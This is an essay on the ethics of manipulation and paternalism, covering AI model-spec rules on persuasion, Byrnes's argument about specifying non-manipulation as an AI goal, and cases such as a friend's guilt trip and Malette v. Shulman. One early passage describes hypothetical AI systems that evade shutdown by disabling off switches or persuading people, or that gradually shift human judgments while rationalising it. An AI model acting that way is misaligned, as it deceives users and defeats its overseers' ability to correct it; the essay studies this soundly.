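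The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, bars a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. This covers one-sided selection more directly than Anthropic's wording does, but it may not apply to Maya's chatbot, which is pursuing the campaign group's agenda. A separate rule on politics generally allows persuasive writing but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. The rule therefore forbids tailoring arguments to the individual in this way but permits piling up facts, which was much more persuasive in the *Science* paper. OpenAI could reply that exploiting knowledge about someone is wrong even when it hardly works, just as a failed guilt trip is still an attempt to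 manipulate.

### Whether an AI system could have "don't manipulate" as a goal

These rules leave the meaning of "manipulation" unsettled. People can live with this because courts and companies can settle hard cases as they come up. But some researchers hope to give future AI systems a lasting aim of not manipulating anyone. Steven Byrnes argues in his forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the concept isn't solid enough for that. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A system without it could avoid shutdown by disabling its off switch or by talking people out of wanting to use it.

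Byrnes thinks that people distinguish good advice from manipulation partly by whether they like the result and partly by a mistaken picture of free will. In this picture, a person's choice is their own if it starts with them and has no earlier cause, and they are manipulated if it really started with somebody else. But every choice has causes. A very capable AI system would understand those causes well, and the better it could predict people, the less sense it could make of the idea that some of their choices simply start with them.

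He looks for a replacement and rejects each candidate:

- An AI system could avoid changing what people want at all. But telling someone a plain fact can change what she wants, so this would rule out informing people too.
- It could have no preference about what people end up believing. But Byrnes wants AI systems to explain difficult things, and he thinks nobody can explain something well without caring whether the listener understands it.
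- It could move people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. He takes this more seriously, but doubts that such reflection has a definite result and doesn't know how to train a system to aim at it.
- It could copy human judgments about which influences are acceptable. But a system with some other goal could gradually shift those judgments, and at each step it could tell itself that it was giving helpful advice.

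One commenter replied that a general intelligence has to split problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them must somehow avoid hijacking one another. If so, there may be a natural form of non-manipulation that any such system would have to discover. The commenter admitted that this argument leaves open what that form is. Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that people stay on track by keeping the larger goal in mind.

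Most philosophers who define manipulation don't rely on the view of free will that Byrnes attacks. On a reasons-responsive view, for example, Maya's choice can be fully determined by earlier causes and still be her own, as long as she would have chosen differently given good reasons to. This condition still has meaning if an AI system can predict what she will do. A correct prediction that she would change her mind on learning the true collision figures would show something about how well she responds to reasons.

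But Byrnes's practical worry doesn't depend on free will. Every definition so far has borderline cases that people disagree about, such as sincere flattery, the camping trip and 25 true facts in ten minutes. A person trying not to be manipulative runs into these cases now and then, and she can ask a friend. A powerful system pursuing a particular result and forbidden only to manipulate would have a reason to look for them. Byrnes is writing about hypothetical systems with motives modelled on the human brain, and he declines to say whether the argument applies to today's language models.

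## Why manipulating someone for her own good is thought wrong

Byrnes is worried about systems that would steer people towards the systems' own goals. It is harder to say what is wrong with steering someone towards a goal she has chosen herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution.

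The encyclopedia doesn't say which tactic Irving uses, so suppose it is a guilt trip. Tonya has spent three weeks alone in a flat, and her sister lent her the deposit. She tells Irving that she misses her partner and may go home at the weekend. Irving reminds her how her partner treated her, but it makes no difference. So he dwells instead on what the loan cost her sister and how crushed her sister would be, until Tonya feels that going back would be a betrayal. Irving doesn't believe this. He knows that her sister lent the money gladly and would lend it again. Tonya stays, the temptation passes, and a year later she is safe and glad she stayed.

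Harm to the person manipulated is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it can't be the whole explanation. Iago's lies led Othello to kill his wife and then himself, and manipulation within a couple can lead to subordination and abuse, as it may have done with Tonya's partner. Irving's guilt trip, however, left Tonya much better off. It may have given her an unpleasant evening, and perhaps made her a little easier for the next person to guilt-trip. Even if it had done neither, most people would still think it better if Irving had helped her honestly. If he had known that a truthful phone call from her sister would work just as well, he would have had a moral reason to arrange the call instead, and harm to Tonya can't explain that reason. Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the person manipulated.

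### Whether Irving undermined her autonomy

Many philosophers say that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, but Irving seems to have supported Tonya's. In Frankfurt's terms, she is like the unwilling addict. She wants to go back but doesn't want to act on that desire, and Irving helped keep her from acting on it. The encyclopedia also gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own motives.

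A defender of the autonomy explanation could accept that these cases involve no wrong. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the phone call would have been preferable. A better defence is that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy that evening while increasing it overall. The temporary loss explains why the phone call would have been preferable, and the overall gain explains why he was still right to act if no honest method would work. But this defence assumes that someone may reduce a person's autonomy now to give her more later. People who think autonomy should be respected, rather than treated as a quantity to increase, will say that Irving was not entitled to make that trade for her.

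The defence also assumes that Tonya's temptation was a lapse and not a change of mind. She might have learned something about her partner since she left, or found that she couldn't afford the flat. If she had thought it over and decided to return, Irving would have been overriding her current decision in favour of an old one. A change of mind is easy to mistake for a lapse when the new decision looks foolish. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of a similar mistake, arguing that they were too quick to suspect manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices the two men considered irrational.

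### Sarah Buss's two arguments

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate others has little to do with autonomy. She thinks people can govern themselves under a good deal of non-rational influence. One of her arguments is that manipulators don't take away the other person's choice, and usually depend on that person making one. Irving, for example, needed Tonya to think about her sister and decide to stay, whereas locking the door would have taken the decision away from her.

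The usual reply is that governing oneself requires more than making choices, and that false beliefs like Othello's can undermine it. But this reply is much less helpful in Irving's case, because Tonya's exaggerated guilt led her to achieve her own goal.

Buss's other argument is that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation. She calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is courtship. A man on a second date might hide his nerves, pretend to like her favourite band and wait a day before calling to avoid seeming too keen. Few people would want a suitor who announced each of these calculations. If people who value governing themselves would accept this treatment, the value of self-government can't be grounds for forbidding it.

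One can answer that manipulation is not wrong if the person would accept it. Aylsworth, for example, argues in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that advertising that manipulates someone's desires can be justifiable if he accepts it. But people may accept a result without accepting how someone brought it about. Greenspan suggests that manipulation may be justified only when the person would endorse the process as well as the end. Students whose teacher hid the problems in her subject to avoid putting them off might later approve of both. But Tonya might be grateful that she stayed and still tell Irving that he shouldn't have used her sister.

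Eric Cave, whose idea of motive manipulation was discussed earlier in connection with subliminal advertising, accepts Buss's point about ordinary seduction but thinks autonomy can explain what is wrong with a more unusual kind. His example in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* (2014) comes from Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists, *The Game*. In a restaurant, Ross Jeffries asks an uninterested waitress questions that remind her of being attracted to someone. Using something like hypnosis, he links those feelings to particular gestures and objects, then uses them to attach the feelings to himself.

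An ordinary seducer finds out what a woman likes and pretends to have it. This changes her beliefs about him, and her desire responds to those beliefs. Jeffries changes the waitress's motives without trying to make her believe anything, and in a way that gives her no chance to change them for a reason. Cave thinks this breaks a moral rule he calls modest motive autonomy, under which people should avoid threatening others' capacity to manage their own motives through reflection. He treats it as one moral rule among several, so other considerations can outweigh it.

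The book may exaggerate how well the technique works. Even so, Cave has a good answer to Buss, because someone who enjoys courtship has no reason to accept what Jeffries does. But Cave's rule doesn't apply to Irving. Cave says that getting someone to give a consideration much more weight than it deserves does not bypass her rationality in his sense, and this is what Irving did with the loan.

Greenspan describes a colleague who always raises serious administrative matters when you are about to teach, looking so agitated that you agree just to calm things down. Eventually you see through this and start refusing. Greenspan thinks he still violates your autonomy, because he introduces distractions that don't belong in your deliberation. But you refuse him for good reasons, so it is hard to see how he makes you any less self-governing. It seems more accurate to say that he fails to respect your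 ability to decide. He can do that without reducing the ability, and Irving could fail to respect Tonya's ability to decide even while improving it.

### Using someone merely as a means

The best-known principle about this kind of disrespect is Kant's formula of humanity, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Under this principle, people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant roughly meant the capacity to set oneself goals by reasoning. The word "merely" matters, because people use each other as means all the time. Tonya uses a locksmith to make her flat safer, and he uses her to earn a fee, but each has agreed to the arrangement. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree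 to this treatment.

Christine Korsgaard explains in *The Right to Lie* (1986) why a lender can't agree to be deceived by a man who falsely promises to repay him. To agree to something, a person has to know what is happening and have some power over it. Coercion takes away the power, and deception takes away the knowledge. The lender can't agree to getting a false promise while he believes it, even if he is so generous that he would have given the man the money if asked. If he sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, he is giving a present, which isn't the transaction the man proposed.

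In *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), Onora O'Neill asks whether a person could have agreed or refused, given how the other person was acting. She distinguishes this test from two others based on consent. Actual consent is too weak a test, because someone can agree to a thing she has misunderstood. Hypothetical consent, meaning what a fully rational person would agree to, can be used to justify overriding what a real person says she wants. O'Neill's test explains why doing someone good is not a complete defence. Tonya's gratitude a year later suggests that she would have agreed to the result, but it doesn't show that Irving gave her any chance to agree or refuse.

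By Korsgaard's and O'Neill's test, Irving treated Tonya in a way she couldn't have agreed to at the time, even though he did it for her own good. His guilt trip depended on her not knowing what he was doing. If he had said, "I'm going to make your sister sound more hurt than she would be, so that you'll stay," the guilt would probably have had little effect.

But she could have agreed earlier. Suppose that on the day she left she had told Irving, "If I ever talk about going back, say whatever it takes to stop me." She would have given permission in advance for a deception she couldn't knowingly accept when it happened. Surprise parties are similar, since nobody can agree to one on the night and still be surprised. The test therefore has to allow for standing permissions, which friends often leave unspoken.

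It also explains little about open pressure. If Irving had told Tonya that he would sulk for a month if she went back, she would have known exactly what he was doing and could have put up with the sulking, so both of Korsgaard's conditions would have been met. Anyone who thinks the sulking would also have wronged her needs a different explanation.

### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills offers one that may cover both. She says that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin's honest persuader treats reasons as justifications, so he stops when he notices that his argument is unsound. A manipulator can keep using a bad argument as long as it has the effect he wants.

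Irving began that evening by offering Tonya justifications. Her partner had treated her badly, which Irving thought was an excellent reason to stay away. When that didn't move her, he looked for something that would, and he would have talked about her mother or her cat if either had been more likely to work. Someone who sulks to get her to stay is also relying on what works, since his bad mood doesn't justify her staying.

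Mills's contrast allows appeals to feelings. Irving could have asked Tonya to remember how frightened she was on the night she left, since if her fear was justified, it was also a good reason to stay away. Kantian explanations of this kind can seem to leave no room for such appeals. On Thomas Hill's summary of Kant's view, people should reason with each other rather than use "nonrational techniques". Read strictly, that would rule out most of what friends say to each other in a crisis.

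A harder question is whether Irving treated Tonya as a thing by using levers on her for one evening. He listened to her for hours, tried arguing first, and cared about her for her own sake. He didn't generally see her as someone to manage or cure, which is the attitude Strawson described. The Kantian can answer that the formula covers how someone treats a person on a given occasion as well as his overall attitude to her. A man who has been honest with his wife for twenty years still fails to respect her if he then lies to her about money.

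### Whether Irving served Tonya's ends or his own

Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation is especially objectionable because manipulators exploit people's ability to act for reasons. In his words, the victim's practical agency "is coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Iago needs Othello's judgment to carry out his plan, whereas a thief can steal your coat while you sleep. Kant thought the capacity to act for reasons was central to humanity, so manipulation looks like a very direct way of using someone's humanity as a mere means.

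But Irving was trying to help Tonya reach her own goal, not to ruin her or gain anything for himself. Renzo replies that someone who manipulates a person to help her get what she wants has made her happiness his own end, but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her ends. The manipulator is still imposing an end on her, namely that she should achieve her goal.

This reply works well if Tonya has changed her mind. People are entitled to give up their goals, even good ones, and Irving would be holding her to one she had dropped. It works less well if she still wants to stay away but is finding it difficult, because then Irving has imposed only a way of reaching her own goal.

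Renzo's "and how" is meant to cover that, but it covers too much. Suppose Irving had said nothing about the sister and invited Tonya to a film on the evening when he knew her partner usually phoned. He would have influenced how she pursued her goal without consulting her, yet hardly anyone would think he had used her as a mere means. Unlike the guilt trip, the invitation wouldn't have made her reasoning worse. So imposing an end doesn't seem to be what makes the guilt trip wrong.

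Renzo's definition of manipulation applies better, because it includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Tonya stayed away because she felt guilty about the loan, when she had far better reasons in how her partner treated her. This could matter once she has repaid her sister, because the guilt will go and Irving has done nothing to strengthen those better reasons. That is a real complaint against him, though a fairly modest one if she never feels tempted again.

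### Explanations that don't start with Kant

Sunstein thinks people who care only about welfare should also call manipulation wrong, because outsiders probably lack critical information that the chooser has. Tonya knows much better than Irving what her partner is like when he apologises, whether her money will last and how lonely the flat is at night. If Irving manipulates her, he replaces her judgment with his own, though he has seen much less of her life.

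This is a good reason to distrust people who manipulate others for their own good, since manipulators are likely to overrate how much they know. It is a weaker objection to Irving, who was relying on a decision Tonya had made with all her own knowledge. It also can't explain any wrong that remains when the manipulator turns out to be right. Sunstein says that Kantians and welfarists can agree that manipulation is wrong, but they may disagree about Irving. A welfarist may think his guilt trip did a lot of good and little harm, while a Kantian can still object to it.

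Noggle defines manipulation as getting people to make mistakes, and concludes that it is bad because mistakes are bad. Tonya's mistake was to feel guiltier than the situation called for, and Irving used it to prevent a much worse one. This explains why what he did was bad but still worth doing.

However, the badness of a mistake doesn't seem to explain why manipulation wrongs someone. Suppose Tonya's sister had left a tired, garbled voicemail, and Tonya had wrongly concluded from it that her sister would be crushed. Tonya would have felt the same excessive guilt and stayed for the same wrong reason, but her sister wouldn't have wronged her. People often feel violated by manipulation, but not by a misunderstanding. Noggle could say that causing a mistake on purpose is worse than causing one by accident. But then much of the explanation depends on Irving's purpose, and very little on how bad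 the mistake was.

Belohrad argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is prima facie immoral because it always deceives people about the manipulator's intentions. This applies to Irving if he pretended to be worried only about the sister, but not if he told Tonya that he was trying to stop her going back.

In Greenspan's view, manipulation is wrong, when it is, because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange between two people. She compares it to price-fixing. The manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice, with or without deceiving her, and sometimes openly. In one of Greenspan's examples, a boss makes his employees talk as if they had volunteered for jobs he assigned them. They may know what he is doing, but it is hard for them to object because they have to treat him as a benefactor.

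Whether manipulation is unfair depends on the relationship. Someone who is feeling low can hardly complain if a friend cheers her up by steering the conversation towards the good things in her life, because we give friends some authority to look after us. Greenspan is also more tolerant of manipulation by people in a weak position, such as an employee whose boss will accept only ideas he thinks are his own. Even authority that someone has openly granted has limits. In Greenspan's version of the story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens' song, and they take the chance to mutiny.

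Whether Irving wronged Tonya depends partly on what their friendship allows. If she had asked him to help her keep away, he had some licence to distract her and cheer her up, but probably not to make her feel like a traitor to her sister. Greenspan borrows a test from the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that appropriate trust can survive knowledge of what it depends on. Tonya trusted Irving to tell her roughly what her sister felt. If she learned that he had been counting on her readiness to feel guilty, she might believe him less the next time he warned her about her partner, when she badly needed to listen.

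Greenspan therefore explains why the same tactic can be fine between one pair of friends and hurtful between another, which a general rule about reasons or mistakes doesn't easily do. But people can come to expect bad treatment in a relationship. Tonya's partner might say that guilt and sulking were how the two of them talked, and after several years she might have come to expect them. Greenspan can answer that the terms of a relationship also have to be fair. That seems right, but her account then needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from what the couple are used to.

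### Whether the wrong is always something else

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, contrary to what most of these explanations assume. In her view, wrongful manipulation influences a person's practical reasoning by means other than giving them more reasons, and in doing so infringes some other right they have against interference.

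Gibert's evidence is a set of cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without seeming to wrong him. A saleswoman shows a customer suits before ties so that the ties will seem cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that he will take bad shots. A negotiator flatters the man she is bargaining with. Gibert thinks this is fine, but it would be wrong for the negotiator to bring up something shameful from his past so that he would be too upset to bargain well.

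In Irving's case, this means looking for a right he infringed. If he gave Tonya a false picture of her sister's feelings, he infringed her right not to be misled. If he read her messages to find out what would make her feel guilty, he infringed her privacy. If he did neither, and just talked about the loan with a sorrowful face until she gave in, Gibert may have to say that Irving did nothing wrong.

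Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, objects that Gibert can't keep adding rights whenever a case looks wrong. In one of her cases, which resembles the story of David, Jack and Susan, Molly makes a true remark to Tom so that he will wrongly conclude that her friend isn't interested in him. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled, but has no general theory of which such rights people have. A theory that includes a right not to be misled but no right against manipulation would be hard to defend, since the two are so similar. Parmer adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and Gibert would have to explain why that complaint is never quite accurate.

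Parmer points out that many people do object to the tactics in Gibert's examples. Sports penalise some kinds of gamesmanship, and American lawyers have to follow rules about candour in court. Where a tactic is acceptable, he thinks a convention makes it so. Boxers may knock each other out, but this doesn't show that knocking people out is generally harmless. Gibert asks why a negotiator who has accepted manipulation would still have a complaint when someone uses his shameful past. Parmer answers that the negotiator has given up one claim and kept others. He can still object to the invasion of his privacy, just as I can object if I let you into my house and you smash things in it.

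Parmer explains the games better, but his theory needs a list too, one of the conventions that exempt people and what each allows. If Parmer is right, "you manipulated me" is a complete complaint for Tonya to make to Irving, who then has to justify what he did. If Gibert is right, Irving can fairly ask her what else he did wrong.

Cohen also denies that manipulation as such is even pro tanto wrong. He argues that none of the features said to make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if some manipulation deceives people, some exploits them and the rest disrespects their autonomy, then every case is still pro tanto wrong, though for different reasons. Cohen needs cases with none of these features to rule that out, and he finds them in the small kindnesses he counts as manipulation.

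He also argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad, because it helps people when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. Irving tried the guilt trip after rational persuasion had failed. But it also had several of the features that Cohen lists as making an influence more clearly manipulative. Irving got into Tonya's head, exploited a vulnerability and hid what he was doing. Even if most manipulation is as harmless as soothing a nervous guest, Irving's may not have been.

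### The captured bomber

The encyclopedia's other Tonya, who has hidden a bomb in a city, helps to show what kind of wrong this might be. If it is morally acceptable for Irving the interrogator to manipulate her, then either the lives at stake outweigh the wrong or manipulating her isn't wrong in this case.

One way to tell whether manipulation was wrong but outweighed, or not wrong at all, is to ask what the manipulator owes the other person afterwards. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you had to take a stranger to hospital, you did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an apology because he had a real claim on you, even though something more important outweighed it. Gibert applies a similar test to a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Nobody thinks the negotiator should apologise, and she concludes that the manipulation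 involved no wrong that needed to be outweighed.

Parmer replies that locking people up is normally a serious wrong, yet nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for arresting him either. By taking hostages, he forfeited his claim not to be locked up, and Parmer thinks he forfeited his claim against manipulation in the same way. Gibert asks why he should lose that claim rather than, for example, only the right to carry on with his plan. Parmer says one could ask the same about the arrest, since the police could disarm him, free the hostages and let him go. Both questions show that forfeiture needs a theory of which claims wrongdoers lose and against whom, but neither shows that he has forfeited nothing.

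The bomber may not have lost her claim completely. Greenspan discusses the interrogation trick in which one officer bullies a suspect so that he will turn gratefully to a kinder one. She thinks a suspect who shows every sign of resisting straightforward methods may have no reasonable objection to this, but one who would have responded to honest reasons can resent it. If Greenspan is right, the bomber loses her claim only when frankness looks hopeless, and Irving should ask her directly first if there is time.

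Now suppose that the bomber says nothing, and Irving manipulates her mother, who knows nothing about the bomb. He lets her think that her daughter is ill and needs help, and she tells him where her daughter has been staying. The same lives are at stake, and he is right to do it. But the mother hasn't forfeited her claim not to be manipulated. It seems clear that Irving owes her an explanation and an apology afterwards, because she still has that claim even though it was outweighed.

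In the case of the abusive partner, Tonya is in the same position as the mother. She did nothing to lose her claim to honest treatment from her friend. If the guilt trip was justified, it was because she was in danger, and Irving still owes her something once the danger has passed. At the very least, he should tell her that her sister would never have thought she was a traitor.

### When giving someone good reasons is disrespectful

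Most of these explanations treat reasoning with someone as the respectful alternative to manipulating her. George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that reasoning can be disrespectful too, when someone gives another person reasons, for her own good, because he doubts that she can find or weigh them herself. This can convey his doubt to her, and it can also intrude before she has had a chance to think for herself.

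Suppose Irving never mentions the sister. Every evening he sends Tonya a long message about why she shouldn't go back, and everything in it is true and relevant. He puts no pressure on her except through the argument. But Tonya lived with her partner for years, and when Irving tells her that the man was cruel, he implies that she might have overlooked it. And if she was slowly working out why she had to leave, he takes away her chance to reach that conclusion on her own. That chance may matter a great deal to someone whose partner taught her to doubt her own judgment.

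Accounts based on trickery, levers or mistakes can't easily explain what is wrong here, since Irving offers good reasons and offers them because they are good. Tsai's objection applies whether or not Tonya has asked Irving to stop, unlike the complaint against someone who keeps arguing after she has said she doesn't want to hear it.

Tsai claims that giving reasons can be disrespectful, which leaves room for cases where it is still the right thing for a friend to do. Telling Tonya something she had no way of knowing, such as that her partner has been asking where she lives, implies nothing about her ability to think. Distrusting her judgment is also sometimes reasonable, since she may have told Irving herself that she can't think straight for an hour after her partner phones.

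The guilt trip also expressed distrust, but Irving hid it. Greenspan notices that people can feel insulted when someone handles them too delicately, because it suggests they can't cope with plain speaking. If Tonya found out about the guilt trip, she might feel more insulted by it than by the nightly messages, which she could at least answer. Irving could avoid much of both problems by first asking her whether she wanted his opinion or just company until the weekend was over.

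## A blood transfusion against a patient's instructions: deciding without consent

Irving tampered with Tonya's decision, but she still made it herself. A doctor whose patient is unconscious has to decide for her unless she has left instructions. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal ruled that a doctor had wronged his patient by disobeying her instructions, which he had read, even though he may well have saved her life.

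### The card in the purse

On 30 June 1979, Georgette Malette, 57, was in a car that collided head-on with a truck. Her husband, who was driving, died. She arrived unconscious at the hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, bleeding heavily from her head and face. David Shulman, a family doctor working a shift in the emergency department, gave her fluids to keep up her blood pressure.

Then a nurse found a card in Mrs. Malette's purse. It was in French and she had signed it, but it was not dated or witnessed. On it, she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and asked that nobody give her blood or blood products under any circumstances. She accepted substitutes such as saline, and said she fully realised the implications of her refusal. Jehovah's Witnesses base the refusal on a biblical command to abstain from blood, and the court understood them to believe that they would lose their resurrection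 and eternal salvation if they accepted it.

Her blood pressure fell sharply. Shulman knew about the card, but he gave her the transfusions himself. About three hours later, her daughter arrived, told him that her mother would not want blood, and signed a document forbidding it. He continued because he thought it was his professional responsibility and because he had doubts about the card. He thought Mrs. Malette might have left the religion since signing it, signed it under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks. She might also have changed her mind if a doctor could have told her she was about to die. She recovered well, went home six weeks after the accident, and sued him the following year.

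### What the court decided

The trial judge praised Shulman's treatment of Mrs. Malette and found that it had done her no bodily harm. But he held Shulman liable for battery, which includes deliberately touching someone without their consent in a way that offends a reasonable sense of dignity. He awarded Mrs. Malette $20,000, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

The appeal judges started from the right of a competent adult to refuse any treatment, even if she may die and everyone else thinks her foolish. In an emergency, a doctor may treat someone who can't consent, because he can assume that the patient would want help. Shulman could not assume this, because Mrs. Malette carried a card refusing blood transfusions. His lawyer argued that a refusal counts only if a doctor has first explained the risks. The judges answered that she had signed the card for occasions when no doctor could explain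 anything to her. Shulman honestly doubted that the card expressed her wishes, but he had no evidence. If he had, he could have treated her like any other emergency patient.

The lawyer also argued that the damages should be nominal because she had done so well. The judges thought this argument had some force, but they left the award alone because the trial judge had found that she suffered mentally and emotionally. The money therefore did compensate her for a kind of bad result. Without that distress, she might have received much less, but Shulman would still have been liable for giving her blood without permission.

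The transfusion may have done Mrs. Malette terrible harm if she was right about God, so we can't simply say that her case ended well. To separate the wrong from the harm completely, suppose that another patient refuses blood because she finds the idea disgusting. A doctor transfuses her while she is unconscious, and within a week her disgust has gone and she is glad to be alive. The court's principle still protects her, because it doesn't require a patient to have good reasons. Many people would agree that she has a complaint, even if she decides not to make it.

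### Five explanations of the wrong

In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant described a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children who can't tell what is good for them. He called it the greatest despotism imaginable. Such a ruler is benevolent and may even make people happy, but Kant objected that they have to wait passively for him to decide how they ought to be happy, when each of them is entitled to seek happiness in his own way as long as he leaves others the same freedom. This explains why Shulman's kindness was no defence. But Kant was describing permanent subjection to a ruler, and Mrs. Malette lost control over her treatment for a day, so we need a further argument to show that a single decision of this kind wrongs someone.

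In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. One of his reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. Sunstein gives the same reason for extending his welfarist objection from manipulation to paternalistic coercion.

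Shulman knew far more about blood loss than his patient, Mrs. Malette, but she knew far more about what it would be like for her to live with having received blood. Neither had special knowledge of whether God forbids transfusions, and her interests depended heavily on that. Mill's argument that people know their own interests best therefore gives only a general reason to leave such decisions to patients, and it fails whenever an outsider knows better. Mill also argued that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, which applies to Mrs. Malette even if her theology was mistaken.

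In the 1980s, T. M. Scanlon described three reasons people have for wanting a choice. Someone ordering dinner wants to choose because her choice is a good guide to what she will enjoy. Someone hanging pictures in her flat may want to choose them even if a decorator would choose better, because she wants the room to reflect her taste. And where adults normally decide for themselves, someone may want to choose because she can reasonably take not being allowed to as a judgment that she is incompetent.

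All three reasons for wanting a choice apply to Mrs. Malette, and the second seems the most important. She wanted what happened to her body to express her faith, and a doctor can't do that for her by making a wiser choice. Scanlon's account also explains why some decisions matter more than others, such as why nobody would have sued Shulman over the brand of saline he chose. But the account only explains why people have reason to want choices, and someone can have good reason to want a thing without having a right to it.

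Seana Shiffrin's 2000 account of paternalism focuses on the paternalist's attitude towards the other person. In her view, paternalists substitute their own judgment or action for someone else's, in a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think their own is better. They need not be acting for that person's good. If your brother takes over your wedding speech because he thinks you will bore the guests, he is being paternalistic towards you for the guests' sake. The Ontario court used nearly the same words as Shiffrin when it said that a doctor may not overrule a patient by "substituting his decision for hers".

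But Shulman had two kinds of reason for giving the transfusion. He was putting his judgment in place of Mrs. Malette's to the extent that he thought refusing blood was a mistake, but to the extent that he thought the card might not express her decision, he was trying to work out what she had decided, which isn't insulting. The trial judge found him well-motivated throughout and still held him liable. Shiffrin can explain why people resent being overruled, but Mrs. Malette's legal complaint didn't depend on what Shulman thought of her.

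Stephen Darwall's account fits this better. He argued in 2006 that paternalism is mainly a failure to recognise a person's authority to demand that others leave certain choices to her. In his example, a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is bad, which gives anybody a reason to help end it, or you could tell him to get off, which appeals to your authority over your own foot. Similarly, a doctor could think very highly of Mrs. Malette's judgment and still ignore her authority to refuse a transfusion.

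The objection that Darwall's account only restates the problem has some force, since saying that the patient has authority over her treatment is nearly the same as saying that others wrong her by overruling her. Darwall describes what kind of wrong this is, but Mill and Scanlon do more to explain why people should have this authority and how far it should extend.

### Whether dignity adds anything

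Courts and philosophers often describe the same wrong as an offence against dignity. Dignity was once the high standing of a noble or a bishop, who could expect others to treat him with deference and hear him before deciding his affairs. Jeremy Waldron argues that modern societies have given everyone this rank, so an assault on a farm labourer is now as serious an affront as an assault on a duke used to be. On this view, a doctor who ignores an adult's refusal treats her as having the lower rank of a child or a ward.

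Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* article that medical ethics would lose nothing by dropping the word "dignity". In her view, it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, and appeals to it either restate clearer ideas vaguely or are slogans. When people demand death with dignity, for example, they usually mean that doctors should follow the dying person's wishes about treatment.

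Macklin seems right about Mrs. Malette. The legal definition of battery mentions dignity, but the argument in the rest of the judgment would work without the word, because it depends on her right to decide what others do to her body. Someone who thinks that human life itself has dignity might even take this as a reason to give her the blood.

Other cases are harder for her. Suppose nurses leave a man with advanced dementia half-dressed in a corridor and joke about him. He can't make decisions about his care, and he doesn't notice the jokes. The nurses have treated him as someone who no longer counts, even though they haven't overridden any choice of his. Or suppose a hospital obeys written refusals from most patients but ignores those from Jehovah's Witnesses because the staff think they are cranks. Each Witness loses the same control over her body as any other patient whose refusal doctors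 ignore, but she can also complain that the hospital gives her a lower standing than everyone else.

Macklin could answer that both are failures of respect for persons, which was half of her formula. They are, but respect for persons must then include more than respect for their choices, and dignity as standing is a reasonable name for the rest. It explains what people without autonomy are still owed, and why unequal treatment adds an insult. When a doctor overrules a competent adult, autonomy alone explains most of the wrong.

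The word "dignity" has also been useful in practice. In 1972 Robert Perske wrote about the "dignity of risk" for people with intellectual disabilities, whose carers often kept them safe by letting them do almost nothing. He wanted them to have the chance to take prudent risks and sometimes fail. Many of them could not have met a philosopher's standard for autonomous choice, so an argument based only on respecting such choices would have helped them less.

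### How much people will pay to decide

People seem to value deciding for themselves even when it gets them nothing else. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this with a game played for real money. One player, the principal, controlled a project. She could choose which version to pursue and how much effort to make, where more effort raised the chance of success but cost her money. Or she could hand both choices to a second player, the agent, whose interests partly differed from hers. Before learning how much effort the agent would make, she stated the minimum she would require from the agent to give up control.

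If the agent offered exactly that minimum, she should have found keeping control and handing it over equally attractive. Each option was in effect a lottery with a known chance of success and known payments. Later, the researchers showed her the same two lotteries with nothing left to decide, and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the payments, she would have valued them equally. But on average, people valued the lottery from handing over control 16.7 percent more than the one from keeping it.

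Suppose a principal values her own lottery at 100 points and the agent's at 117. If she treated them as equally good in the first part of the experiment, keeping the decision must have been worth about 17 points to her. A large majority of participants valued control for its own sake. A later replication in France and Japan found the same preference, but neither a wish for power over the other player nor a wish for independence from him seemed to explain it. In another experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly cared much less about keeping control than individuals did, while teams that argued cared a great deal.

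This suggests that overruling someone makes her worse off in a way that a welfarist should count, even when the result is good. It doesn't show that she has a moral right to decide. In the game, the principal's choices also affected what the agent earned, so part of what the principal paid to keep was control over someone else's income. Managers may enjoy deciding things for their staff, but that gives them no right to do so. If a strong preference created a right, a doctor who cared enough about being in charge could gain a right to overrule his patients.

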